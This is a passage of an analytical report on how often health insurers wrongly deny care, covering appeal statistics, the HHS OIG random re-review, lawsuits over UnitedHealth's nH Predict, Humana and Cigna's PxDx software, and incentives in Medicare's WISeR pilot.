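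An appeal may also succeed because the file has changed. In response to the June studies, AHIP, the insurers' trade association, pointed out that doctors' offices often add information on appeal that was missing from the original request, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*. AHIP added that some denials have administrative causes, such as a provider outside the plan's network. If the warehouse worker's doctor sends the forgotten therapist's note with the appeal, the reversal counts toward the overturn rate, even though a complete original request could have prevented the denial.

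Insurers may also reverse denials they believe were correct. CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)* requires a Medicare Advantage plan that upholds its own denial to send the file to an outside reviewer. If the reviewer sides with the patient, that hurts the plan's star rating, Medicare's public quality score. KFF suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals may prefer to reverse a denial rather than take that risk. Reversing denials on appeal costs an insurer little when few patients appeal. Out of 1,000 nursing-facility denials, patients appeal 180 and insurers reverse 171, so 829 denials still stand.

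Medicaid managed care and the marketplace have no automatic outside review, and their overturn rates in 2025 were 20 to 24 percentage points lower than in Medicare Advantage. This would make sense if plans concede appeals to avoid review, but the three groups of patients also need different services. The Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals* reports that outside reviewers received more cases over time and overturned a smaller share. Plans may have become better at applying the rules, or they may have learned to concede earlier in cases they would lose.

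Some denials that insurers uphold on appeal are also wrong. In New York, patients who lose an internal appeal can go to an independent reviewer, and the state publishes results by insurer. Those reviewers reversed 43.1% of the Anthem denials they examined and 51.1% of Aetna's, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*. The researchers assumed that each reversal was correct but acknowledged that patients may have supplied new information by the time of the independent review.

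### How wide the range is

Even if every appeal outcome were correct, appeals would leave the false share of denials very uncertain. Let a be the share of denials that people appeal and v the share of those that insurers overturn. Suppose that every overturned denial was false and every upheld one was correct. Let u be the false share among denials that nobody appealed, which is unknown. The false share of all denials is then

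a × v + (1 − a) × u.

If every uncontested denial was correct, u is 0 and the false share is a × v. If every one was wrong, u is 1 and the false share is 1 − a × (1 − v). For nursing facilities, the false share is therefore between 17% (0.18 × 0.95) and 99% (1 − 0.18 × 0.05).

In its *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics*, the insurer Select Health lists 42,983 non-urgent requests, 2,461 denials, 152 appeals and 147 reversals. The overturn rate on appeal was 97%, but only 6% of all denials were reversed.

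| Denials | Minimum false share | Maximum false share | Maximum if uncontested denials are no worse than appealed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 9% | 98% | 81% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 17% | 99% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 13% | 82% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 13% | 77% | 36% |
| Select Health, 2025 | 6% | 99.8% | 97% |

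The gap between the minimum and the maximum equals the share of denials that nobody appealed, so a higher overturn rate raises both by the same amount.

The last column also assumes that uncontested denials are false no more often than appealed ones, which makes the overturn rate the maximum share of denials that could be false. This narrows the range considerably for long-term care hospitals, to between 13% and 36%, but hardly at all for nursing facilities. The assumption is reasonable when doctors choose the strongest cases to appeal, but it fails if the patients with the clearest claims are too ill to pursue them.

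The minimum may also be too high. If half of the nursing-facility reversals came from new documents or from insurers giving in, it would fall from 17% to about 9%. A rate of 9% would still mean a substantial number of false denials, but it is far below 95%.

For a patient who qualifies, the more relevant figure is the false denial rate, the share of requests meeting the rules that insurers refuse. In 2024 Medicare Advantage insurers refused 7.7% of all requests. Assuming every approval was correct, the false denial rate was 0.8% if 9% of those refusals were false, and 7.5% if 98% were. Appeal records alone can't narrow this range.

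### What selective-labels methods add

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the correct answer (the label) is known only for cases that someone selected. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant commits an offense before trial only if a judge releases that person. Lenders see repayment only on the loans they make. Accuracy measured on the known cases can differ greatly from accuracy on the rest.

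When nothing is known about how the cases were selected, Liu and colleagues use worst-case reasoning, an approach that goes back to the economist Charles Manski. The minimum and maximum above are a simple example. Narrowing the range requires an assumption about who appeals.

Analysts can assume that, among denials that look the same in the recorded data, the appealed ones are typical of the rest. They can then give more weight to appealed cases from groups that appeal less often. Suppose an insurer issues 400 denials for scans and 600 for therapy. Patients appeal 120 of the scan denials and win 90% of those appeals, and they appeal 30 of the therapy denials and win 40%. The raw overturn rate is 120 out of 150, or 80%. If the appealed cases are typical of their own type, 360 of the scan denials and 240 of the therapy denials were false, which is 60% of all denials.

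The correction removes only the selection explained by factors recorded in the data. If doctors appeal scan denials mainly when the notes are persuasive, and the dataset doesn't measure persuasiveness, 90% is still too high for scans. The method also needs a reasonable number of appeals of every type. At Kaiser's 1.6% appeal rate, each appealed denial represents about 60 others, so a handful of unusual appeals could determine the result.

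Another approach uses differences between the people who select which cases get labeled. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats those differences as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects which labels we see but not the labels themselves. For appeals, the decision-makers could be hospital case managers. If a hospital randomly assigns patients to two of them, both managers' patients should have the same underlying share of false denials. Say one manager appeals 80% of denials and wins half of those appeals, so between 40% and 60% of the denials are false. The other appeals 10% and wins 90% of those appeals, which gives a range of 9% to 99%. Since the share should be the same for both, it must lie between 40% and 60%.

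This works only if the two managers differ in no relevant way except how readily they appeal. If the persistent one also writes better initial requests, that manager's denials will be a different mix of cases. The approach could still be valuable, because one hospital that appealed nearly everything would narrow the range more than many hospitals that rarely appeal.

These methods deal with missing labels but generally assume the known ones are correct. If an insurer reversed a correct denial to avoid outside review, the label is wrong, and reweighting would spread the mistake to the uncontested cases.

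### A random sample from one week of 2019

Random re-review avoids both problems, because investigators pick the cases at random and independent experts judge them. The main example is HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Fifteen of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, together covering nearly 80% of members, listed every denial they issued from June 1 to 7, 2019. The investigators randomly drew 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials. To limit the paperwork, they undersampled the insurers with the most denials, then weighted the results to correct for this.

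They discarded 70 of the 500 cases because the insurer had not refused anything on the merits. Some were duplicate claims, for instance, and others were bills for services that the insurer had already paid for through a flat fee. All but three were payment denials. Over the whole week, an estimated 110,000 of the 270,000 recorded payment denials fell into these categories, so raw counts of denied claims may greatly overstate how often insurers refuse to pay.

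Specialists in medical billing codes checked the remaining 430 cases against Medicare's coverage rules and, for payments, the insurer's billing rules. In 162 cases a physician also judged whether the patient needed the service. If the physician thought the service was unnecessary, the denial generally counted as correct, but if the physician thought it was necessary, a panel of three physicians had to agree before the denial could count as false. This extra step for findings against the insurer probably lowered the estimates.

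| | Prior authorization | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 247 | 183 |
| Denials that week, after exclusions | 12,273 | 160,378 |
| False share of denials | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 8.9% to 19.3% | 11.7% to 26.8% |
| Projected false denials that week | 1,631 | 28,949 |

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. The interval for payments is wide partly because one insurer issued so many of the denials. Only 31 eligible cases represented that insurer's 66,608 denials, so changing the verdict on one of those cases would move the overall estimate by more than a percentage point.

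Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty. If the reviewers wrongly sided with the patient in 5% of the cases that the insurer had decided correctly, the measured share of false denials would be almost 14% when the true share was 9%. The three-physician panel guards against that. The reviewers could also have missed false denials, because they saw only the records that insurers sent and could not check whether other evidence existed, including evidence that a doctor never submitted.

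Multiplying the week's projections by 52 gives about 85,000 false prior authorization denials and 1.5 million false payment denials a year at these insurers, if that week in June was typical.

### What caused the false denials

In prior authorization, many of the false denials came from insurers' own criteria. One patient still had pain and weakness in a hand five months after a fall. The insurer refused an MRI because it required an inconclusive x-ray first, although Medicare has no such requirement. The physicians noted that an x-ray might not show injuries to small bones, muscles and ligaments, and that waiting could make the damage worse. Another insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years.

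Other denials came from requests for unnecessary documents. One insurer refused Botox for a bladder condition because it said it had no records of the patient's earlier use of the drug, but the records were already in the file.

Most false payment denials in the sample resulted from human error in manual review or from faulty claims software. In one case, a reviewer overlooked the prior authorization for a cancer patient's radiation treatment. In another, software selected the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider, so the provider appeared to be outside the insurer's network. Unlike a reviewer's oversight, a software fault repeats until someone notices it, and the insurer told investigators that this one might have affected 163 other payment requests.

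HHS OIG's sample contained too few false denials to estimate how common each cause was across all denials, so we cannot tell what fraction came from software. The study also predates the use of language models in this work.

### The industry's reply

Whether all of the 13% were false depends on the standard. Medicare's manual said that insurers' criteria could be "no more restrictive" than traditional Medicare's, but CMS officials told investigators that insurers could add criteria if these were evidence-based and did not contradict Medicare's rules. On that reading, an insurer might lawfully require an x-ray before approving a scan. HHS OIG said it could not tell whether CMS would consider some of these denials allowable. The 2024 rule against stricter criteria makes the insurers' defense much weaker for denials issued since then.

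In a legal commentary, Pandya and a co-author accused the inspector general of "fanning the fire of criticism" and ignoring evidence that Medicare Advantage gives people access to necessary care. That evidence doesn't affect the estimate, since a plan can serve most members well and still refuse some who qualify. Pandya and the co-author also argued that the study played down the CMS requirements that insurers must follow, an objection that is relevant to denials based on insurers' own criteria.

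A better argument for insurers is that they refuse only a small share of requests. They denied 5% of prior authorization requests in 2018. If 13.3% of those denials were false, insurers falsely denied about 7 of every 1,000 requests. They refused 9.5% of payment requests, and the estimate for false denials is about 17 of every 1,000. These error rates are low by the standards of many administrative systems, but they still affect many people.

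A sample of only denials also gives no information about false approvals. An insurer could have reduced its false denials by approving more requests, including some that didn't qualify. The inspector general looked at false approvals in other work, which AHIP cites, and estimated in 2018 that traditional Medicare had paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion for care that was unnecessary or unreasonable. Comparing two gatekeepers properly would take random samples of both approvals and denials from each.

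### How 13% fits with 80%

Medicare Advantage insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials in 2019, while the re-review found that 13% of denials that year were wrong. Both figures can be right because the re-review sampled denials at random, whether or not anyone had appealed them.

For every 1,000 prior authorization denials in 2019, patients appealed 75 and insurers reversed about 60. The re-review implies that 133 of the 1,000 were false. If all 60 reversed denials were false, that leaves 73 false denials among the 925 that nobody appealed, or 8%. Appealed denials would then be ten times as likely to be false as the rest. In the earlier formula, the false share would be much closer to its minimum of 6% than to its maximum of 98%.

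The re-review casts doubt on whether all 60 reversals corrected false denials. Its reviewers estimated that only 2.8% of denials, or 28 in 1,000, were of requests that met the rules and were reversed within three months. The other 32 reversals could reflect new documents, concessions or decisions made after three months. If so, 105 of the 925 uncontested denials (11%) were false. The evidence for this is weak because the confidence interval for the 2.8% runs from 1.4% to 5.7%, and its upper end is close to the 6% that insurers actually reversed.

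| Per 1,000 denials in 2019 | All 60 reversals corrected a false denial | Only 28 did |
|---|---|---|
| False denials among the 75 appealed | 60 | 28 |
| False denials among the 925 not appealed | 73 | 105 |
| False share of uncontested denials | 8% | 11% |

Both versions put the share of uncontested denials that are false at around one in ten. This is an average across all services, and the share may be much higher for nursing-facility denials.

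The re-review also shows that appeals correct only a small share of false denials. In the sample, insurers reversed every false prior authorization denial that someone appealed, but about four fifths of all the false denials (10.5 of the 13.3 percentage points) were still in place three months later, mainly because nobody had appealed them.

### The next re-review

No one appears to have published a newer random re-review of Medicare Advantage denials. CMS audits a sample of insurers each year and checks some of their denials, but does not calculate what share were wrong. In November 2026 UnitedHealth released an audit of how its insurance arm writes its medical policies. The audit found few faults, but Pifer Parduhn (2026) pointed out in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that it did not examine how reviewers apply those policies to patients. An audit like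 that could catch an unjustified x-ray requirement, but it would miss the overlooked records and the wrong tax number.

The HHS Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) has started another study of care after a hospital stay. It announced the project in May 2026 and expects to finish the series in the 2028 fiscal year. LeadingAge quotes the agency's plan for "an in-depth review of a sample of case files," which could show how many of the uncontested nursing-facility denials were false. In September, HHS OIG also announced *MAOs' Use of Prior Authorization for Part B Drugs* (2026), a review of insurers' documentation for drugs that patients usually receive in a clinic.

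If about 13% of denials are false, re-reviewing a simple random sample of about 1,100 would give a margin of error of two percentage points, and a sample of about 270 would give four. But a regulator that wants to compare insurers or types of service needs a separate sample for each, and the 2022 study was too small for such comparisons.

If regulators trusted the appeal outcomes, they could save money by sampling only the uncontested denials. Suppose reviewers took 400 nursing-facility denials that nobody had appealed and found 10% of them false. The formula would then give an overall false share of 0.17 + 0.82 × 0.10, or about 25%, with a margin of error of roughly two and a half points. Re-reviewing some of the appealed denials as well would show how many reversals depended on new documents. States already re-review random samples of food-assistance cases every month, so the method is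 familiar to government.

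## What lawsuits over insurers' algorithms have shown

A random re-review requires the insurer's files, which outsiders rarely see unless a regulator or judge orders their release. Patients have sued UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna over software that they blame for false denials. The suits have not yet produced an error rate for any of the programs, although people often quote one.

The best-known case is *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, which two families filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. It concerns nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that handled half of the nursing-facility requests in the inspector general's 2026 study.

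### How nH Predict estimates a stay

A Medicare Advantage insurer first decides whether to approve a patient's admission to a nursing facility. After admission, it periodically reviews whether to keep paying, and it can end coverage with a few days' notice.

nH Predict estimates how long the stay will last. According to the patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of six million. It then estimates the care the patient will need, the length of the stay and a discharge date. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) adds some other outputs, including the risk of a return to the hospital and the places where similar patients went next.

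An estimate like this describes earlier patients, and if it is close to their median stay, about half of them stayed longer. Their stays also depended on when insurers stopped paying, so the database is an imperfect record of how much care people needed. Medicare coverage depends on whether the patient needs daily skilled nursing or therapy that, in practice, only a nursing facility can provide. A predicted stay of 17 days doesn't show whether a particular patient still meets that rule on day 18.

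The plaintiffs, citing an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, allege that UnitedHealth set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, and disciplined or fired employees who deviated from the projections. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, so the target could work only as an average over many patients. A coordinator with 100 such patients would have 20 extra days to share among them, and one extra week for one patient would use about a third of those days unless others left early. UnitedHealth denies the allegation in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

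### What happened to the patients

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke a leg and an ankle in a fall in May 2022. According to the families' original *Class Action Complaint* (2023), he spent about a month in a nursing facility without exercise while the bones healed, then began physical therapy. UnitedHealth paid for his care from July 1 to July 20, then stopped, telling him more days were not medically necessary. His therapist's notes recorded weakness and reduced mobility. The family appealed without success and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until Lokken died a year later.

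The two complaints give similar accounts of other patients.

| Patient | What UnitedHealth refused | Appeals | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dale Tetzloff, 74, stroke | Ended coverage after 20 days, and again after 40 | Won one, then lost | Paid over $70,000 and died in October 2023 |
| Glennette Kell, knee and artery injury | Ended coverage after about two weeks | Won one, then lost two | Paid about $10,000 to stay |
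| Darlene Buckner, open-heart surgery | Refused admission to rehabilitation or a nursing facility | Won within a day | Went home, entered a facility five days later, then returned to the hospital |
| Carol Clemens, collapse from low blood oxygen | Ended coverage after about two weeks, and again after a second admission | Lost three | Fell at home after the first denial and had a severe brain bleed |
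| Frank Perry, head injuries from falls | Ended several stays after about ten days to two weeks | Lost four | Fell repeatedly and returned to the hospital |

Buckner's case shows that a denial can do harm even when the insurer quickly reverses it. The approval arrived the next day, but by then Buckner had gone home and needed a new referral from another doctor.

These accounts come from the patients' side, and UnitedHealth denies many of the details or says it can't confirm them. Even if every detail is accurate, some of the denials may have been correct under the coverage rule, because a patient can be too frail to go home safely and still not need skilled care every day. When UnitedHealth rejected Lokken's appeal, it told him that he had no acute medical issues, fed himself and needed little help with washing. His family and therapist thought he still needed intensive therapy. No independent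 re-review of his file is public.

Appeals about ending a stay go first to a Quality Improvement Organization, an outside body that reviews these decisions for Medicare. Those reviewers sided with UnitedHealth against Clemens and Perry every time. They ruled for Kell at first but later sided with UnitedHealth. In all, Lokken and the five patients in the table won three appeals and lost at least ten. People who win their appeals and keep their coverage have little reason to sue, so this record isn't evidence that UnitedHealth is usually right.

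### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth's position is that nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, work for naviHealth. They can approve care but can't deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether a patient qualifies, the case goes to one of about 122 physicians, who review the patient's records against Medicare's criteria. According to the company, those physicians don't rely on nH Predict. An Optum spokesperson also told Becker's, for its report *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial*, that the tool is not generative AI. (Optum is the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth.)

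UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use the estimate to help decide when to review a stay. The timing could affect the outcome even if a careful physician makes every denial. If each review independently carries a 10% risk of a false denial, a patient who faces three reviews has a 27% risk of at least one. A program that leads to earlier reviews can therefore increase false denials even if it never recommends a denial.

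UnitedHealth also says that naviHealth has never used nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term care hospitals, and that coordinators stopped using it for any part of prior authorization in May 2023. If so, the program played no part in three of the denials described above. UnitedHealth refused Buckner's admission in November 2023, and two of the stays it ended for Perry were in inpatient rehabilitation facilities.

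*The AIgorithm That Said No* (Dinerstein, 2026) describes a peer-reviewed outside study of the program, which found that care after hospital stays fell by 13%, mainly because nursing-facility stays became shorter. The share of nursing-facility stays longer than 30 days fell by 7.1 percentage points, or 56%. Deaths and hospital readmissions did not increase.

Both sides can use this result. It suggests that many of the lost days had little medical value, although deaths and readmissions wouldn't capture a slower recovery or a family's $12,000 monthly bill. But the program is unlikely to have only helped families plan for discharge, since that alone probably wouldn't cut long stays by more than half. The physicians' and coordinators' reviews may have caused some of the reduction. UnitedHealth began using nH Predict on the same day that naviHealth took over its reviews, so the effects of the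 algorithm and the reviews are difficult to separate.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

Both complaints open by claiming that UnitedHealth knew its program had a 90% error rate. A later paragraph gives the basis for this figure, which is the plaintiffs' belief that more than 90% of denials are reversed either on internal appeal or by an administrative law judge, a federal official who hears later appeals. That paragraph begins "upon information and belief," a phrase lawyers use for something their clients believe but haven't yet proved.

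The figure is therefore the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and the plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If patients appealed 0.2% of denials and won 90% of those appeals, about 0.2% of all denials would be proven false, but the true share could be more than 99.9%.

The plaintiffs argued that UnitedHealth can deny care freely because almost nobody appeals, citing an appeal rate of 0.2%. KFF calculated that rate for marketplace plans in 2021, a different market from Medicare Advantage, and most of those denials were of claims for care that patients had already received. In Medicare Advantage, patients appealed 11.5% of denials in 2024, so the argument is weaker there, but it still has some force.

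Even as an overturn rate, the 90% figure is incomplete, because it leaves out appeals to the Quality Improvement Organizations, where Clemens and Perry lost. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay when a case reaches an administrative law judge, so that no one gets far enough to challenge the whole system. If so, many reversals at that stage are concessions by the insurer.

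The 90% also isn't the error rate of nH Predict. The program predicts a number of days, so its error would be the difference between the predicted stay and the stay the patient needed. The accuracy of that prediction doesn't determine whether a denial was correct. Dinerstein warns that reversals on appeal differ from statistical error rates, but a footnote to the same article compares the inspector general's 13% with an "error rate" of 80% for the algorithm.

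The inspector general's naviHealth figures aren't a test of nH Predict either. They cover requests for admission in June 2024, and UnitedHealth says coordinators had stopped using the program for those requests a year earlier. The figures also leave out stays that the insurer cut short.

### What the court has decided

On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the Lokken case, including the claims of unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith, as Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. He found that the federal Medicare Act overrode them. He let two claims proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. Both rest on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

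This narrowed the case to a question that doesn't depend on whether any denial was false. UnitedHealth could have broken its promise by letting a program make the decisions, even if every decision was right. The plaintiffs also seek damages on the theory that they paid too much for their plans, so they could win without anyone calculating an error rate. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (August 2026) addresses that theory in opposing UnitedHealth's attempt to add a defense based on the rates it files with regulators.

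UnitedHealth then asked to split discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, into two stages. It wanted the first to cover only whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases, and to provide broader evidence only if the case survived. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused in the *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025). Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that the judge expected the split to cause delay and duplicate work.

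The most important ruling for measurement is the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on March 9. Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents from as early as 2017, two years before it started using the program, because a change in its practices could be evidence of what the program did. UnitedHealth did not have to produce the program's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines. The court later extended the original 21-day deadline to April 29, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

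The case is still far from a verdict. When UnitedHealth filed its answer on September 4, 2026, the court had not yet certified a class, which would allow the named patients to sue on behalf of everyone in their position. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until December 31 to request certification and set December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. In a later *Scheduling Order* (2026), Elkins moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to October 14 and asked both sides to propose new dates for the rest. Estates now represent five of the eight patients in the amended complaint.

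### Documents that could show an error rate

UnitedHealth had agreed or offered to produce some material before the March order, and Elkins added more.

| Material | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Documents analyzing nH Predict | How far predicted stays differed from actual ones |
| Records of UnitedHealth's internal AI review board | Whether the company measured the program's errors |
| Pay and evaluation records for coordinators and medical directors | Whether there was a 1% target |
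| Policies since January 2017 | Whether the rules for ending stays changed when the program arrived |
| Claims data and counts of termination notices | How many stays the insurer cut short |
| A sample of patients' coverage files | Whether each denial followed Medicare's rule |

Only the patients' files could give the false share of denials. An expert could treat them as a random re-review, provided that the sample is random and includes people who never appealed. (The March order also covers 300 members of the proposed class, but for them UnitedHealth only has to identify the staff who took part in the decisions to end coverage.)

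To test nH Predict itself, the expert would also need each patient's predicted discharge date and the day coverage ended. If coverage tended to end on or near the predicted date even for patients whose records showed they still needed skilled care, that would be strong evidence that the estimate influenced decisions. Denials clustered around the predicted date wouldn't be enough on their own, because coordinators use the estimate to schedule reviews, and coverage can end only after a review. The expert wouldn't need the source code, although it might explain why the predictions were wrong.

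The results may not become public. Documents produced in discovery go to the other side's lawyers, and companies often ask judges to seal any that become exhibits. A settlement could also end the case before either side publishes an analysis.

### The Humana case

Humana also used nH Predict, and two of its members, JoAnne Barrows and Susan Hagood, sued in Kentucky in December 2023. Barrows, who was 86, had broken a leg and was under doctor's orders to put no weight on it for six weeks. According to their *Class Action Complaint* (2023), Humana ended coverage after about two weeks. Barrows appealed and lost, although she was bedridden and using a catheter. Hagood had a spinal infection, and Humana refused to pay for the second half of a month in a nursing facility, leaving her family with more than $24,000 in costs.

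The coverage question in Barrows's case is hard, though the medical facts are simple. A program that relies on the average stay for similar patients could easily fail to account for a six-week order like this one, which seems a good reason to distrust the program. But an insurer could argue that a patient who can't yet stand needs help with daily life more than daily skilled therapy. To settle the question, a reviewer would need to know which nursing and therapy services Barrows needed each day.

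Barrows and Hagood also cite a reversal rate of more than 90%, appeals by 0.2% of policyholders and a 1% target, but their wording is very close to that of the Minnesota complaint, so their suit isn't a second source for those numbers. In August 2025 the judge dismissed some of their state-law claims and let others proceed, including those for breach of contract and fraud, according to Becker's.

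### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The case against Cigna concerns claims for care that patients had already received, mostly under employers' health plans. Cigna's PxDx software compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis and flags the claim if the pairing isn't on Cigna's list. A company doctor then signs the denials. In 2023, the news organization ProPublica reported from internal Cigna records that the company's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

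That comes to about 100 hours of physician time. Doctors could also have produced the same average by spending two minutes on each of 3,000 claims and no time on the other 297,000. Either way, nearly all of the patients were denied by a doctor who could not have read their medical records.

The speed is strong evidence about who made the decisions, which matters if a plan has promised an individual review by a physician, but it is weak evidence about whether they were correct. A doctor can correctly deny a claim in a second if Cigna's list is accurate and the claim has the wrong code, and can still apply the wrong criteria after spending ten minutes on a file.

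The doctors signed denials so quickly that their signatures added almost no protection. If the list wrongly flagged 10% of 300,000 claims, doctors who read the files and caught two thirds of the errors would reduce the false denials from 30,000 to 10,000. At 1.2 seconds a claim, nearly all 30,000 would remain. The share of denials that were false would then be almost the same as the list's error rate, so an auditor could learn most of what matters by testing the list.

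Cigna denies wrongdoing, Healthcare Dive reported. It has said publicly that PxDx is a simple tool for checking codes on common, inexpensive services, that it isn't AI, and that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody loses care because of it. Whether the software counts as AI doesn't affect whether a denial is false. The timing of the review is a fair distinction from Lokken, since the immediate harm is a bill, but an unexpected bill can still be a serious harm and may make a patient put off the next test.

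Patients sued Cigna in California and Connecticut. In the California case, a *Minute Order* (2026) issued in April set deadlines of October 15, 2026 for requesting class certification and December 23 for Cigna's opposition.

### The Senate's denial rates

A Senate subcommittee investigated UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. *Refusal of Recovery*, its majority staff's October 2024 report, put UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay at 10.9% in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. Elkins cited the investigation as a reason to order the older documents, writing that the rate had "more than doubled" after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

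The program arrived in July 2019, before both of those years, so the figures don't compare UnitedHealth with and without it. The pandemic may also have made 2020 unusual, because insurers suspended some approval requirements that year. The rate also covers several kinds of care, presumably including the rehabilitation and long-term hospital care for which UnitedHealth says it never used nH Predict.

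The increase was 118 denials per 1,000 requests. If 13% of denials were false in both years, false denials rose from about 14 to about 30 per 1,000. If UnitedHealth had simply become better at spotting patients who didn't qualify, false denials might not have risen at all. If all the new denials were false, false denials rose by 118 per 1,000. A jump this large is a good reason to re-review a sample of files from both years.

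Lawsuits are a poor way to estimate how common false denials are. Patients who sue tend to have suffered unusually serious harm, their lawyers choose which stories to tell, and the insurer's strongest evidence may be in files the public can't see. But lawsuits and investigations can uncover things that appeal statistics and re-reviews leave out, such as staff targets, how many seconds a doctor spent on each claim, and what a company knew about its own software. Ziegler (2026), in *AI-Generated Denials*, argues that Medicare should require insurers to disclose more about their denials and make it easier for patients to appeal. If those disclosures included the discharge date the software predicted and the date coverage ended, researchers could begin testing programs like nH Predict without a court order.

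## Medicare's WISeR pilot: paying contractors to review requests with AI

Since January 1, 2026, Medicare has paid technology companies to screen requests for care under a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The pilot applies to traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Traditional Medicare had previously required prior authorization for very little. In each state, one company reviews the requests and may use AI to do it. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, plans to run the pilot until the end of 2031.

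The pilot began with 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, including steroid injections into the spine for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Waste is a real problem. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, criticizes the pilot but accepts that paying doctors for each service can encourage them to order too many. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* found that spending on skin substitutes ranged from $143 per person in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma. Differences in patients' wounds are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

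### Asking first or treating first

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) lets a doctor ask for approval before providing a service. The contractor should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. If the doctor instead provides the service first, Medicare holds the claim while the contractor asks for the medical records, which the doctor has 45 days to send.

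Contractors may use software to help with any decision, but a clinician must confirm that a request doesn't meet Medicare's coverage criteria before the contractor refuses it. The doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and can ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise.

A formal appeal is harder to file, because the doctor must first provide the refused service anyway, bill Medicare and have the claim automatically denied. Few clinics will implant an expensive device under those conditions. A patient who goes without the service has no denied claim to appeal, so overturn rates will be an even poorer guide to false denials here than in Medicare Advantage.

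Contractors can also refuse a request because it contains technical errors or too little information, and the guide's conditions for payment don't exclude these procedural denials.

### What a false denial earns

The contractor earns 25% of what Medicare typically pays for a service in the area if its refusal lasts, and nothing if it approves the request. CMS first subtracts a discount for the share of claims that Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025, and it can also cut the payment for poor quality scores. The contractor loses the payment if the doctor resubmits within 120 days and wins approval, or if an appeal succeeds.

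Suppose Medicare typically pays $4,000 for a service and the discount is 10%. A lasting refusal then earns the contractor $900. Suppose also that the clinician's review costs $50 and that reversing a refusal takes a second $50 review. The table shows what the contractor gains or loses on an average false denial, compared with letting the software approve the request. It also includes a $300 service.

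| Share of false denials reversed | $4,000 service | $300 service |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Gains $831 | Gains $15 |
| 50% | Gains $375 | Loses $41 |
| 90% | Loses $5 | Loses $88 |

If few refusals are reversed, a false denial earns the contractor almost as much as a correct one. For the expensive service, false denials stop being profitable only when doctors get about 90% of them reversed, compared with about 15% for the cheap one. Requiring a clinician therefore discourages false denials of cheap services much more than of expensive ones. The dollar amounts are invented, but the pattern follows from the payment rule.

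The contractor's cost of a false denial, as defined earlier for insurers, is negative, so a stricter approval threshold never lowers its short-term income. Medicare also gains, because it keeps the other $3,100 whether or not the patient qualified.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that the pilot's design discourages wrongful denials. The contractor gets one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and must cover the cost of each further review. CMS also audits decisions against the coverage criteria, reduces payments for inaccurate or late decisions, and can withhold payment or remove a contractor from the pilot.

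Removal is probably the strongest of these deterrents, because a contractor could lose years of income. The quality penalty is much weaker. Low scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that obtained CMS's reporting guide. A contractor can make up for a 10% cut by issuing 11% more refusals that stand.

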